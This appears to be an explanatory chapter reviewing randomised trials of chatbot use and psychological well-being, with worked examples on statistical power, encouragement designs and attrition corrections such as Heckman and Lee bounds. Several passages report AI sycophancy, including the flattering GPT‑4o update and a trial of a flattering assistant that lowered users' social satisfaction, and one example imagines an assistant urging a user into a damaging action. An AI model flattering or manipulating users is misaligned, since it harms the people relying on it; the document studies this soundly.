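*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and found no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

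This null result doesn't rule out small differences, despite the trial's size. Each mode had about 327 people, so the smallest detectable difference between two modes is 2.8 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.22 SD, more than four times the harm in the invented trial. The smallest detectable difference between two of the nine groups, with about 109 people each, is 0.38 SD.

Researchers can detect smaller differences by adjusting for each person's starting score. Someone who is lonely in week 0 will probably be lonely in week 4, and that part of the variation has nothing to do with the assistant. If starting and final scores have a correlation of ρ, the adjustment multiplies the smallest detectable difference by √(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.8, the factor is 0.6, so the smallest detectable difference falls from 0.22 SD to 0.13 SD, and a harm of 0.05 SD would still be too small to detect.

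The trial's other main finding was that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. This comparison is observational despite the random assignment, because participants decided how long to talk. Adjusting for loneliness in week 0 wouldn't remove the influence of later events, such as a breakup in week 2.

Comparing voice with text only among heavy users has a similar flaw. If an engaging voice keeps people who would have given up on text after a few minutes, the heavy users in the two groups are different kinds of people. To learn how the amount of use affects people, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by assigning some people five minutes a day and others thirty.

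*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the effects of personalising a chatbot. It analysed 992 people who had talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, which is too short to detect slow effects. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and the third's had no information about the user. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they said they had disclosed, or whether they regretted sharing information.

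On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than those in the unpersonalised group. Memory could not have caused this, because the chatbot with memory had nothing stored yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been its instructions on how to personalise, which the unpersonalised chatbot didn't have. Anyone who compared the groups only at the end of day one might have wrongly attributed the effect to memory.

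### How the model behaves

OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025 includes no later measurements of the people who used it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the effects of repeated AI flattery. The trial randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks.

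All three assistants ran on the same dated snapshot of GPT‑4o. The researchers instructed the flattering one to affirm the user's views. Models tend to flatter even without such an instruction, so the researchers made the neutral one by adding a step that removed validating language from each reply. The challenging one's conversation history included a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws. Participants chose from 16 topics in which someone had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery should do more harm in conversations on these topics than in an ordinary week of use.

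People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI, but they didn't spend less time with others. They also came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. The two groups didn't differ significantly on the other three primary outcomes (feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself) or on mood-related well-being.

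Ibrahim and colleagues report the drop in social satisfaction as 0.20 SD, a substantial effect for three weeks of conversation. Three things suggest the true figure is lower. First, with about 341 people per group and no adjustment, a difference must reach about 0.15 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, every significant result in the expected direction would overstate it by at least half. Second, social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. Third, for weekly outcomes, the researchers divide the difference by the spread of people's averages over the whole study. That spread is usually narrower than the spread of single scores, which makes their figures larger than those calculated the usual way.

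Participants rated their social satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the no-AI group took only the first and last surveys of the study. Comparisons with that group therefore can't show whether flattery lowered social satisfaction or neutral AI raised it. The comparison between flattering and neutral AI is still useful to a developer choosing between the two behaviours.

The researchers also examined why satisfaction fell. Flattery narrowed the gap between how well people felt the AI understood them and how well they felt other people did, and this statistically accounted for 41% of the drop. But the researchers randomised only the flattery, not how well understood people felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and satisfaction. For example, a quarrel with her husband may leave a woman feeling misunderstood at home and dissatisfied with her social life, whatever her chatbot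 does.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which varied how much a model acted as if it wanted to be the user's friend. In the trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama‑3.1‑70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from its internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show interest in the relationship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers made five versions of the model, each with a different dose of the vector, set by a multiplier from −1 to +1.

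The trial also randomised whether participants discussed emotional matters or UK politics, and whether the model could see earlier conversations. Participants rated how they felt about the model during the trial, and completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being at the start and end.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in AI companionship in future. The effects were usually strongest when the relationship-seeking was moderate, and the most effusive model put some people off.

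None of this carried over into participants' emotional or social health after four weeks. Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD between the friendly and cold versions (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health was 0.04 SD better with the friendly ones (−0.02 to 0.10). Memory made no detectable difference either, although participants clearly noticed it. These null results are much more informative than those of the MIT and OpenAI trial. Two groups of 1,000 would normally give a standard error of about 0.045 SD, but the interval for emotional health implies about 0.026, which shows how much adjusting for starting scores can improve precision.

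Discussing emotional matters left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11).

Some users may be affected more than the average suggests. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the AI even as they liked it less. Ratings vary from week to week, so some people would fit this pattern by chance. The randomised comparison is better evidence, and it implies about one extra case for every 23 people exposed to a friendly model instead of a cold one. That result is borderline, because the researchers tested only for an increase (p = 0.025) and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.05.

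### Why trials need a group without AI

Over the five days of the personalisation study, people in all three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drives these changes more than personalisation does. The random assignment shows that personalisation made little difference, but it cannot show that repeated exposure caused the changes, because nobody in the study had less exposure.

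The ratings could have risen for other reasons. People get used to a questionnaire and may interpret its questions differently by the fifth day. The daily topics may have become more interesting, or someone may simply have grown more comfortable with being in a study. In symbols:

change in a group = effect of the AI + change that would have happened anyway

A single AI group's result mixes both terms together. Subtracting another AI group's result removes the second term, but it also removes any effect the two assistants share.

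The second term is often large when people join a study because they are struggling. Suppose a programme recruits people whose loneliness is 1 SD above average, and scores taken a few weeks apart correlate at 0.7. Without treatment, we would expect their loneliness to fall by 0.3 SD, to 0.7 SD above average, because some of them signed up in an unusually bad week that would probably have passed anyway. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, a fall of several tenths of an SD would be weak evidence that the chatbot helped.

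To get a comparison with less AI use, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one conversation at the start of the month and answered the questionnaires again at the end. People who discussed emotions every weekday ended up about the same as this group (0.01 SD better, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07). People who discussed politics did a reported 0.09 SD better, but the published interval of 0.08 to 0.25 is not centred on that figure, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

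On this evidence, daily emotional conversations did no harm but took the place of something more beneficial. However, people weren't randomly assigned to the two trials. The researchers recruited both samples from the same pool, so a large difference between them is unlikely, but a gap of 0.05 SD could easily come from differences between the people who signed up for a month of daily sessions and those who signed up for a single session. Randomising people between the two trials would have answered the question.

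### A well-being app and a human alternative

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, did include a comparison group without the AI. In autumn 2024 they randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either an app called Flourish or a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks about the user's mood and suggests activities such as writing a journal, walking in nature or complimenting someone. The researchers asked students in the app group to use it at least twice a week for six weeks.

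Loneliness fell in both groups, probably because students make friends as the term goes on. Without a waiting list for comparison, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the app. The fall was somewhat steeper among students with the app. By week 6 they also reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 SD, and their scores for mindfulness and flourishing held steady while those of students on the waiting list declined. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

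The evidence for these gains is weaker than their number suggests. Cachia and colleagues tested whether the two groups diverged over time on eleven measures, some of them components of others, and the significant results have p-values between 0.013 and 0.04. A Bonferroni correction for eleven tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0045, which none of these results would meet. The week-6 difference in positive feelings is stronger evidence, at p = 0.002.

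Students also knew whether they had the app or were on the waiting list. Those with the app may have expected to feel better, or answered generously because they had been given it. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties.

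Even if the benefits are real, they may have little to do with AI. Someone who compliments a friend because an app suggested it might have done the same after reading the suggestion on a poster. A third group given the same activities without a chatbot would have shown what the conversations add.

The trial of first-year students that Dunn worked on had comparison groups of this kind. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports on 296 students in their first term who were assigned to a chatbot, another student or a journal for two weeks. According to UBC News, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and reduced negative mood, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely. With roughly 100 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the chatbot may still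 have modestly increased or reduced loneliness.

### Asking people to talk to AI every day

The largest experiment on AI use itself took place in France in early 2026. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) tested the claim that chatbots remedy loneliness. They asked half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any generative AI tool they liked, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov gives the number of participants as 12,365.

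*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), a plan published before the trial began, sets out opposing predictions. Talking through a worry with an AI might help people put it into words and get support, or it might keep their minds on it. People who feel better might see more of their friends, or an easy conversation with the AI at home might replace an evening out. The plan also raises the possibility that an AI that takes the user's side in a quarrel could make it harder to resolve.

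The main outcomes were life satisfaction, loneliness, happiness and depressed feelings. The researchers also asked for counts, such as how many lunches and dinners people had eaten alone in the past week and how often they had met friends or relatives. They planned to compare everyone as assigned, using the equation

Y₂ = α + βT + γY₁ + θX + error

where Y₂ is a person's score after four weeks, Y₁ is her score at the start, T is 1 if the researchers asked her to talk to an AI and 0 if not, and X stands for characteristics such as age, sex and education. The intention-to-treat effect is β. The plan also corrects for testing several outcomes, and expects 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 SD before any adjustment for starting scores.

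People asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate dinner alone more often. Fréget and colleagues describe the effects as adverse in every category of outcome.

Consistent results across outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem, because loneliness, life satisfaction and mood usually rise and fall together in the same person. The number of dinners eaten alone is stronger evidence, because a count doesn't depend on a person's own standard for loneliness. The "consistently adverse" effects could also be small, because a study of more than 12,000 people could detect even effects of around 0.05 SD, about the size of the harm in the invented trial.

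People seem to have enjoyed the conversations. Osmonbekov reports that the treatment group rated their conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. The control group's ratings presumably came only from people who had chosen to have personal conversations with an AI, so this compares a broad group with a self-selected one. If the enjoyment was real, this is another case of people liking something that isn't doing them good.

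### Non-compliance and the encouragement design

Researchers cannot make 6,000 people confide in a chatbot every day or stop another 6,000 from doing so, so the French trial randomised who was asked to. This is an encouragement design, like Levitt's coin toss. Some people ignore the request (non-compliance), and some of the control group use AI anyway, which contaminates the comparison. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the trial's registration, shows that controls kept using AI as usual and privately noted the days on which they discussed personal topics with it, which may have reminded some of them that they could use AI this way.

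Suppose, in an invented example, that 20% of the control group use an assistant regularly, compared with 50% of the people who receive encouragement. Well-being is 0.03 SD lower in the encouraged group. If nobody does the opposite of what the researchers ask, there are three kinds of people:

| Kind of person | Share | Effect of encouragement on their use |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the assistant regularly anyway | 20% | None |
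| Use it regularly only if encouraged | 30% | Starts regular use |
| Won't use it regularly either way | 50% | None |

If encouragement can affect well-being only by turning people into regular users, the whole 0.03 SD comes from the 30% in the middle row:

0.03 ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.10 SD

Regular use therefore lowers well-being by 0.10 SD among people who become regular users because they were encouraged to. The figure doesn't apply to the half who were never interested, or to the 20% who were already regular users and may have found a way of using the assistant that suits them.

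Both kinds of dilution increase the number of people a trial needs. With full compliance and no AI use among controls, a trial needs about 1,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.10 SD with 80% power. Detecting 0.03 SD takes about 17,400 per group, eleven times as many, so the invented trial, with 10,000 per group, would be too small. As AI spreads, more of every control group will already be using it, and later trials will have to be even larger.

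But an instruction to discuss personal matters every day may well affect people in ways other than through their use of the chatbot. A man who receives it might spend the afternoon going over an argument with his brother and then never open the chatbot, so that his mood changes but his use of AI doesn't. Suppose such brooding lowers well-being by an average of 0.01 SD across the whole encouraged group. The effect of regular use is then (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.07 SD, a third less than the ratio implied. If brooding lowers well-being by 0.03 SD, regular use had no effect. Dividing by 0.3 makes any such error more than three times as large.

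The instruction may also change how people who already used AI every day use it. A woman who had been asking ChatGPT for recipes, for example, may start asking it about her marriage. She counts as a regular user in either group, so using the ratio means assuming that the instruction didn't affect her. If conversations like hers lower well-being by 0.05 SD among the 20% who were already regular users, they account for 0.01 of the 0.03 SD, and the effect on people who became regular users because of the instruction is again about 0.07 SD instead of 0.10.

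If participants overstated their use, the estimate would be too low. The French researchers never saw the conversations, which protected participants' privacy, and relied on people's own counts of the days they complied. Someone who had promised to talk to a chatbot every day may overstate how often they did. In the invented example, if encouragement really raised regular use to only 35%, the effect on the people who became regular users because of it would be 0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.20 SD, twice the first estimate.

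None of these problems affects the intention-to-treat result. A health service deciding whether to advise lonely people to confide in a chatbot every day needs to know the effect of that advice on everyone who receives it, including those who ignore it. The French trial is very well designed to measure this. It provides less evidence on whether existing users should stop, because asking people to start is a different treatment from asking them to quit.

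### Why the findings differ

| Trial | Treatment | Compared with | Length | Main result for well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Personal topics or voice | Other topics or text | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering AI | Neutral AI | 3 weeks | Lower social satisfaction, similar mood |
| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional topics | Political topics | 4 weeks | Emotional health 0.06 SD worse |
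| Fréget and colleagues | Request for daily personal conversations | Usual behaviour | 4 weeks | Worse |
| Cachia and colleagues | App that suggests activities | Waiting list | 6 weeks | More positive feelings, no change in depression or anxiety |

Some of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. Flattering AI didn't reduce the time people spent with others, while the French participants ate more dinners alone. People with flattering and neutral AI had the same number of conversations to fit into their weeks. If those conversations took time away from friends, they would have done so equally in both groups, leaving a difference close to zero. Only the French comparison could show this effect.

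Sample size explains another apparent conflict. The MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant effect of assigning personal topics, but it was far too small to detect a harm of 0.06 SD, like the one Kirk and colleagues found for emotional topics. The UK advice trial, which used a single 20-minute conversation, is also compatible with a small harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had only 183 participants. Even split into just two groups, a sample of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger.

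The purpose of the conversations could explain why the Flourish students did better and the French adults did worse. Flourish prompts people to do something, often with someone else. The French participants had to talk about their experiences, feelings and worries, and their instructions didn't encourage them to turn to other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the flattering AI's advice in their trial was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the rest. Using an assistant to plan a dinner party may affect people differently from using one to go over a grievance.

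In Osmonbekov's article, Fréget similarly suggests that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. A separate experiment with 1,099 people provides some evidence against the part about grievances. Ibrahim and colleagues found that discussing a conflict once with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more than discussing it with a neutral AI did, though twenty-eight conversations might. A French group that kept a daily diary about personal matters would have helped to separate the effect of dwelling on problems from the effect of doing so with an AI.

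But purpose is only one of many differences between the Flourish and French trials. The Flourish trial gave American students access to a purpose-built app, while the French trial studied adults who chose their own tools. The app's users may have expected to benefit, which could inflate a gain. Expecting a benefit does not explain the French harm well, though some participants may have been wary of confiding in a machine from the start. Nobody has randomly assigned people in the same population to the two kinds of conversation, so it remains a guess that purpose explains the different results.

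The trials also used different models. Ibrahim and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT‑4o from November 2024. Kirk and colleagues used Llama because they could alter its internal activity, and they acknowledge that it is far smaller than the leading systems. The French participants used whichever assistants they chose in early 2026, and those assistants could have changed during the month. That result is an average over many products, so no one can tell which of them caused the harm. None of these teams repeated its whole trial on a second underlying model.

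A conflict between the British and French results is harder to explain. In Kirk and colleagues' British data, people who discussed emotional matters every weekday were no worse off than people who had a single conversation. In France, people whom researchers asked to have personal conversations every day were worse off than people who carried on as usual. The British interval extends to a harm of 0.04 SD, so both results could be right if the true harm is very small. The British researchers also screened and monitored their study for safety, kept conversations short and gave people weekends off, which may have limited any harm. Or the British comparison could be biased, because the split between people who had one conversation and people who had twenty wasn't random. The existing data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

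Duration might matter more than any of this. No one in these trials talked to an assistant for longer than six weeks, and the effects were already changing by then. The extra appeal of a friendly model had shrunk by more than half after twenty conversations, while the slight harm from emotional topics appeared only with repeated use. By month six, that harm could have grown, or people could have got bored and stopped. UBC News reports that when the two-week student trial ended, students who had been texting another person were the most likely to continue, and those who had been texting the chatbot were less likely to. When researchers ask people to use an assistant daily for a month, they may therefore overstate how much some would use it on their own. They also can't reproduce the experience of someone who has confided in the same assistant every night for two years.

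## Attrition: who is missing at follow-up

Longer trials could show whether these effects grow or fade, but the longer a trial runs, the fewer people answer its last questionnaire. This attrition always makes a study less precise and can also make its result wrong.

In the invented trial, suppose 60% of group A and 56% of group B answer the week-26 questionnaire. The standard error is then √(1/6,000 + 1/5,600) ≈ 0.0186, so the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.04 SD to 2.8 × 0.0186 ≈ 0.052 SD. The chance of detecting the true harm of 0.05 SD falls from 94% to about 77%.

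If the people who drop out resemble those who stay, attrition only makes the estimates less precise. But suppose 6,000 people in group B would have answered the follow-up, with an average 0.05 SD below group A's, and 400 of them dropped out because they were doing badly. If those 400 averaged 0.75 SD below group A, the remaining 5,600 would have the same average as group A. The data would show no harm, and recruiting ten times as many people would only make the researchers more confident that B is harmless.

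### Why people go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of answering depends on. Data are "missing completely at random" if that chance has nothing to do with the person. For example, a user might switch internet provider, lose her old email address and never see the questionnaire. Losses like this shrink the sample but don't bias the comparison.

Data are "missing at random" if the chance of answering depends only on things the researchers recorded. Younger users may answer less often than older ones. If happy and unhappy 25-year-olds answer equally often, researchers can correct for the shortage of young people. The name is confusing, because the loss is clearly not random across the whole group. In symbols, R is 1 for someone who answers, Y is her outcome and X is what researchers know about her:

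P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

Data are "missing not at random" if the chance of answering depends on the outcome itself, even among people with the same recorded traits. For example, an assistant might encourage a man to send a furious letter to his brother. The resulting harm, which the study set out to measure, may lead him to delete the app and ignore every later email from the company.

The same event can belong to any of these types. Losing contact with a user because her address changed is harmless if she switched email provider, but not if she moved out of the family home on the assistant's advice. Researchers can't tell from the answers they collected whether data are missing at random, because the evidence is in the missing answers.

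### Leaving the study and leaving the product

A person can stop using an assistant and still answer surveys about her life. In an intention-to-treat comparison, a user assigned to version B who deletes it in week 8 still belongs to group B in week 26. Her outcome counts whether she left because B upset her, because it solved her problem, or for some other reason.

Researchers can easily lose track of people who stop using an assistant. If the follow-up questionnaire appears only inside the assistant, those people will never see it, and the trial will compare only the people in each group who liked their assistant enough to keep using it. Many users can leave early. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a ten-month field study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued after the first week. A survey shown on the tracker after that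 week would have missed most participants.

When a study requires participants to use a chatbot, those who dislike it have an added reason to drop out. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports that 18 people did not complete a six-week trial of an exercise-coaching chatbot, possibly because the chatbot was repetitive. If a trial compares two versions of a chatbot, the duller one will probably lose more participants.

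One trial asked people to stop using AI assistants but stay in the study. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 SD two weeks after the ban ended. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the trial, 19% had broken the ban, but they still answered the surveys, so the researchers could keep them in the comparison.

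### How many people come back

Studies can lose many participants within days. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a one-week study that lost 23% of the people who had to talk to an AI companion every day. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a single chatbot session, had lost a third of its participants after a week. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the longest follow-up of the studies here. For it, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, partners or mentors.

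| Study | Time since the start | Share who answered or completed |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 1 week | 77% with the companion, 86% without |
| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | 1 week | 67% |
| Luettgau and colleagues, UK advice trial | 2–3 weeks | About 95% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 85% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 84% with AI, 90% without |
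| Zhao and colleagues | 3 weeks | 86% after the two-week ban, 74% after the one-day ban |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 weeks | 76% and 66% |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | 74% and 70% in the two groups |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 7 weeks | About 72% |
| Levitt's coin tosses | 2 months | 62% |
| Levitt's coin tosses | 6 months | 36% |
| Folk and Dunn's panel | 12 months | 46% completed all four surveys |
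| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 37.1% (439 of 1,182) |

Time explains only part of the variation. Participants in the UK trial were asked to complete one conversation and one follow-up survey, while Ibrahim and colleagues' figure for the AI groups includes only people who completed all 12 conversations. People also tend to leave early. Of the 28 people who dropped out of Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, 89% left before the day-14 survey.

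The choice of denominator can hide early losses. In the breakup trial, 173 people answered a survey after a month. That is 68% of the 254 people in the main sample, but 85% of the 203 who had completed the survey after their first session. Using the smaller group makes follow-up look better than the 67% at one week.

Attrition that differs between groups, called differential attrition, is more dangerous than a low response rate alone. In the companion study, more of the control group stayed, probably because they only had to answer a few questions a day. Zhao and colleagues lost more people from the group with the easier task, possibly because people who kept to the two-week ban received an $80 bonus and the others received $5.71.

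*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* correctly argues that differential attrition doesn't affect the before-and-after change within its chatbot group, but ordinary attrition still can. If people who didn't benefit from the companion dropped out, those who finished would show a larger average improvement than the full group that started.

Researchers often report that attrition did not differ significantly between groups, which is weak reassurance in a small trial. The breakup trial lost 35% of one group and 31% of the other, but with 254 people, only a gap of almost 12 points or more would have been significant. Even identical rates can mislead, because the groups may lose very different people. For example, one chatbot might drive away people it upsets, while another drives away the same number of people by boring them.

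### Correcting for recorded differences

If data are missing at random, researchers can correct for attrition by weighting each answer by 1 divided by the person's probability of responding. The weights for confounding use the same idea, but they are based on the probability of using an assistant rather than of answering a survey.

Suppose group A has 5,000 users under 30, of whom 40% respond, and 5,000 older users, of whom 80% respond. The younger users rate their lives at 6.5 on average and the older users at 7.1, so the true average for the whole group is 6.8.

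| | Answers | Average rating | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2,000 | 6.5 | 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 | 5,000 |
| 30 and over | 4,000 | 7.1 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 5,000 |

The unweighted average of the answers is 6.9, and the weighted average is 6.8. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because each young respondent now stands for more people. The 6,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 5,300 unweighted ones.

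But weighting works only if the young users who answered resemble those who didn't. If the missing young users averaged 6.0, the true average for the whole group would be 6.65, but weighting would still give 6.8.

Maximum likelihood uses the incomplete records instead of reweighting the complete ones. Researchers write down a statistical model of how scores at weeks 0, 13 and 26 relate to each other. They then find the averages, spreads and correlations that make the answers people did give most probable:

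likelihood = product over all people of f(the answers that person gave; θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown averages, spreads and correlations, and f is the probability the model assigns to a set of answers. Someone who answered in weeks 0 and 13 but not in week 26 contributes her two scores.

Suppose the 40% of people who missed week 26 had scored one point lower on average in week 13 than the others, and each point in week 13 goes with 0.7 points in week 26. Estimating the missing scores from week 13 then puts them 0.7 points lower on average, so the estimate for the whole group is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 points below the average among people who answered. This method works best when earlier scores are good predictors. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues found that loneliness at the start predicted loneliness four weeks later with a coefficient of 0.88, where 1 would mean that differences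 between people persisted in full. Over a year, more can happen that earlier scores would not predict.

Zhao and colleagues used maximum likelihood for their main results and response weighting as a check, and the estimates were similar. This agreement offers some protection against a badly specified model. But both methods assume that the data are missing at random, so the estimates could still be biased if people left because of how lonely they had become.

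### Character.AI users after a year

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct for unrecorded reasons for dropping out. They recruited 1,182 American users of Character.AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and invited them back an average of 12 months later.

The researchers measured engagement with the chatbots in three ways. Interaction intensity combined daily time on the platform with answers to questions such as whether talking to chatbots was part of the person's routine. Companionship use was how much people treated the chatbots as companions, and self-disclosure was how comfortable people felt telling the chatbots personal things. Six questions covered well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others. The second survey also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

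Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. People whose intensity of use was one SD higher at the start scored 0.43 SD higher a year later, and they also used the chatbots more for companionship and disclosed more to them. Engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. People who were more engaged at follow-up spent less time with other people, which was associated with lower well-being. Through later engagement, one SD more engagement at the start was associated with well-being only about 0.02 to 0.03 SD lower.

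Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. But they measured later engagement, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so the data would look much the same if unhappy people withdrew from their friends and then turned to chatbots. In a sensitivity check, they replaced engagement at follow-up with simulated mixtures of the first and second measurements. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the earlier measurement got more weight, as we would expect if much of it came from measuring engagement and well-being at the same time.

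Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The researchers kept them in the analysis and set their engagement to zero on all three measures. Dropping them would have limited the study to people who still liked the product, but the results were similar without them.

Scoring everyone who quit as zero hides differences between them, though. A woman who quit because she had made new friends gets the same score as one who quit because a chatbot had frightened her. The paper says in one place that these people had stopped using Character.AI and in another that they no longer used chatbots. Someone who had moved her conversations to ChatGPT would fit only the first description, and zero would be wrong for her. Zero also doesn't suit the self-disclosure measure, because its questions run from 1 to 7 and a person who has quit may still think chatbots are easy to confide in.

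The other 743 people did not return. About 704 of them were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. Of the roughly 478 people who could still be contacted, 92% returned. Most of the loss therefore had little to do with the survey itself, but it may still not be random, because people may leave Prolific when they find a job or become too depressed to continue.

The odds of returning for the second survey were 37% lower for each extra standard deviation of usage intensity, so the panel lost more of the people most important to the study. People who were less happy at the start were more likely to return, which makes simple comparisons between the two surveys unreliable. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41, but at least part of that drop could come from happier people failing to return.

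### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues used a method that the economist James Heckman developed for samples that select themselves. It uses two equations:

a person returns if Zγ + u > 0

Y = Xβ + ε

Z and X are recorded traits, γ and β are how much those traits matter, and Y is the outcome. The term u is the unrecorded push towards returning, and ε is the part of the outcome that the recorded traits don't explain. If u and ε are correlated, people who return will have unusual outcomes even for their recorded traits. Their average outcome is

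Xβ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(Zγ) ÷ Φ(Zγ)

Here ρ is the correlation between u and ε, σ is the SD of ε, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. λ is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance, because a person who returns despite a low chance of doing so probably had a strong unrecorded reason to. Researchers can include λ as an extra variable to estimate and remove the distortion that these unrecorded reasons cause in the outcome.

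This allows for data that are missing not at random, but the standard version assumes that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution. To be convincing, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but is not directly related to the outcome. Without one, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution.

In the Character.AI study, the best candidate for a variable that predicts who returns but does not affect well-being is the number of tasks a person had completed successfully on Prolific. It was the strongest predictor of returning, and the researchers left it out of the equations for well-being. But someone who has completed thousands of paid surveys may be short of money or at home all day, and either could affect their well-being and how many people they see. If so, correcting for attrition this way could make the estimates worse. Zhang and colleagues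 acknowledge that the correction cannot eliminate bias from unobserved factors. It also does not address confounding, which would remain even if all 1,182 people had returned.

### Bounding the damage

Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, do not require a model of why people leave. They give the most pessimistic and most optimistic results that the missing answers allow, assuming that assignment affects response in only one direction. In the invented trial, this assumption means that anyone who would answer under B would also answer under A.

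Group A's 6,000 respondents then include some people who would have stopped answering if they had been given B. Their share is (60 − 56) ÷ 60 = 6.7%, or 400 people. Nobody knows which 400, so researchers try both extremes:

- Remove the 400 most satisfied people from group A. If scores follow a bell curve, A's average falls by 0.14 SD, and the observed difference of −0.05 SD becomes about +0.09.
- Remove the 400 least satisfied people. A's average rises by 0.14 SD, and the difference becomes about −0.19.

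B could therefore be almost four times as harmful as it looked, or it could be good for people, even before allowing for chance. A gap of only four percentage points in response rates prevents the trial from showing whether B does harm.

The range covers only people who would answer under either version, so it excludes anyone B harmed so badly that they stopped answering. The assumption also fails if some people leave because A bores them and others leave because B upsets them. The response rates could then be identical, and the bounds would shrink to a single, wrong number.

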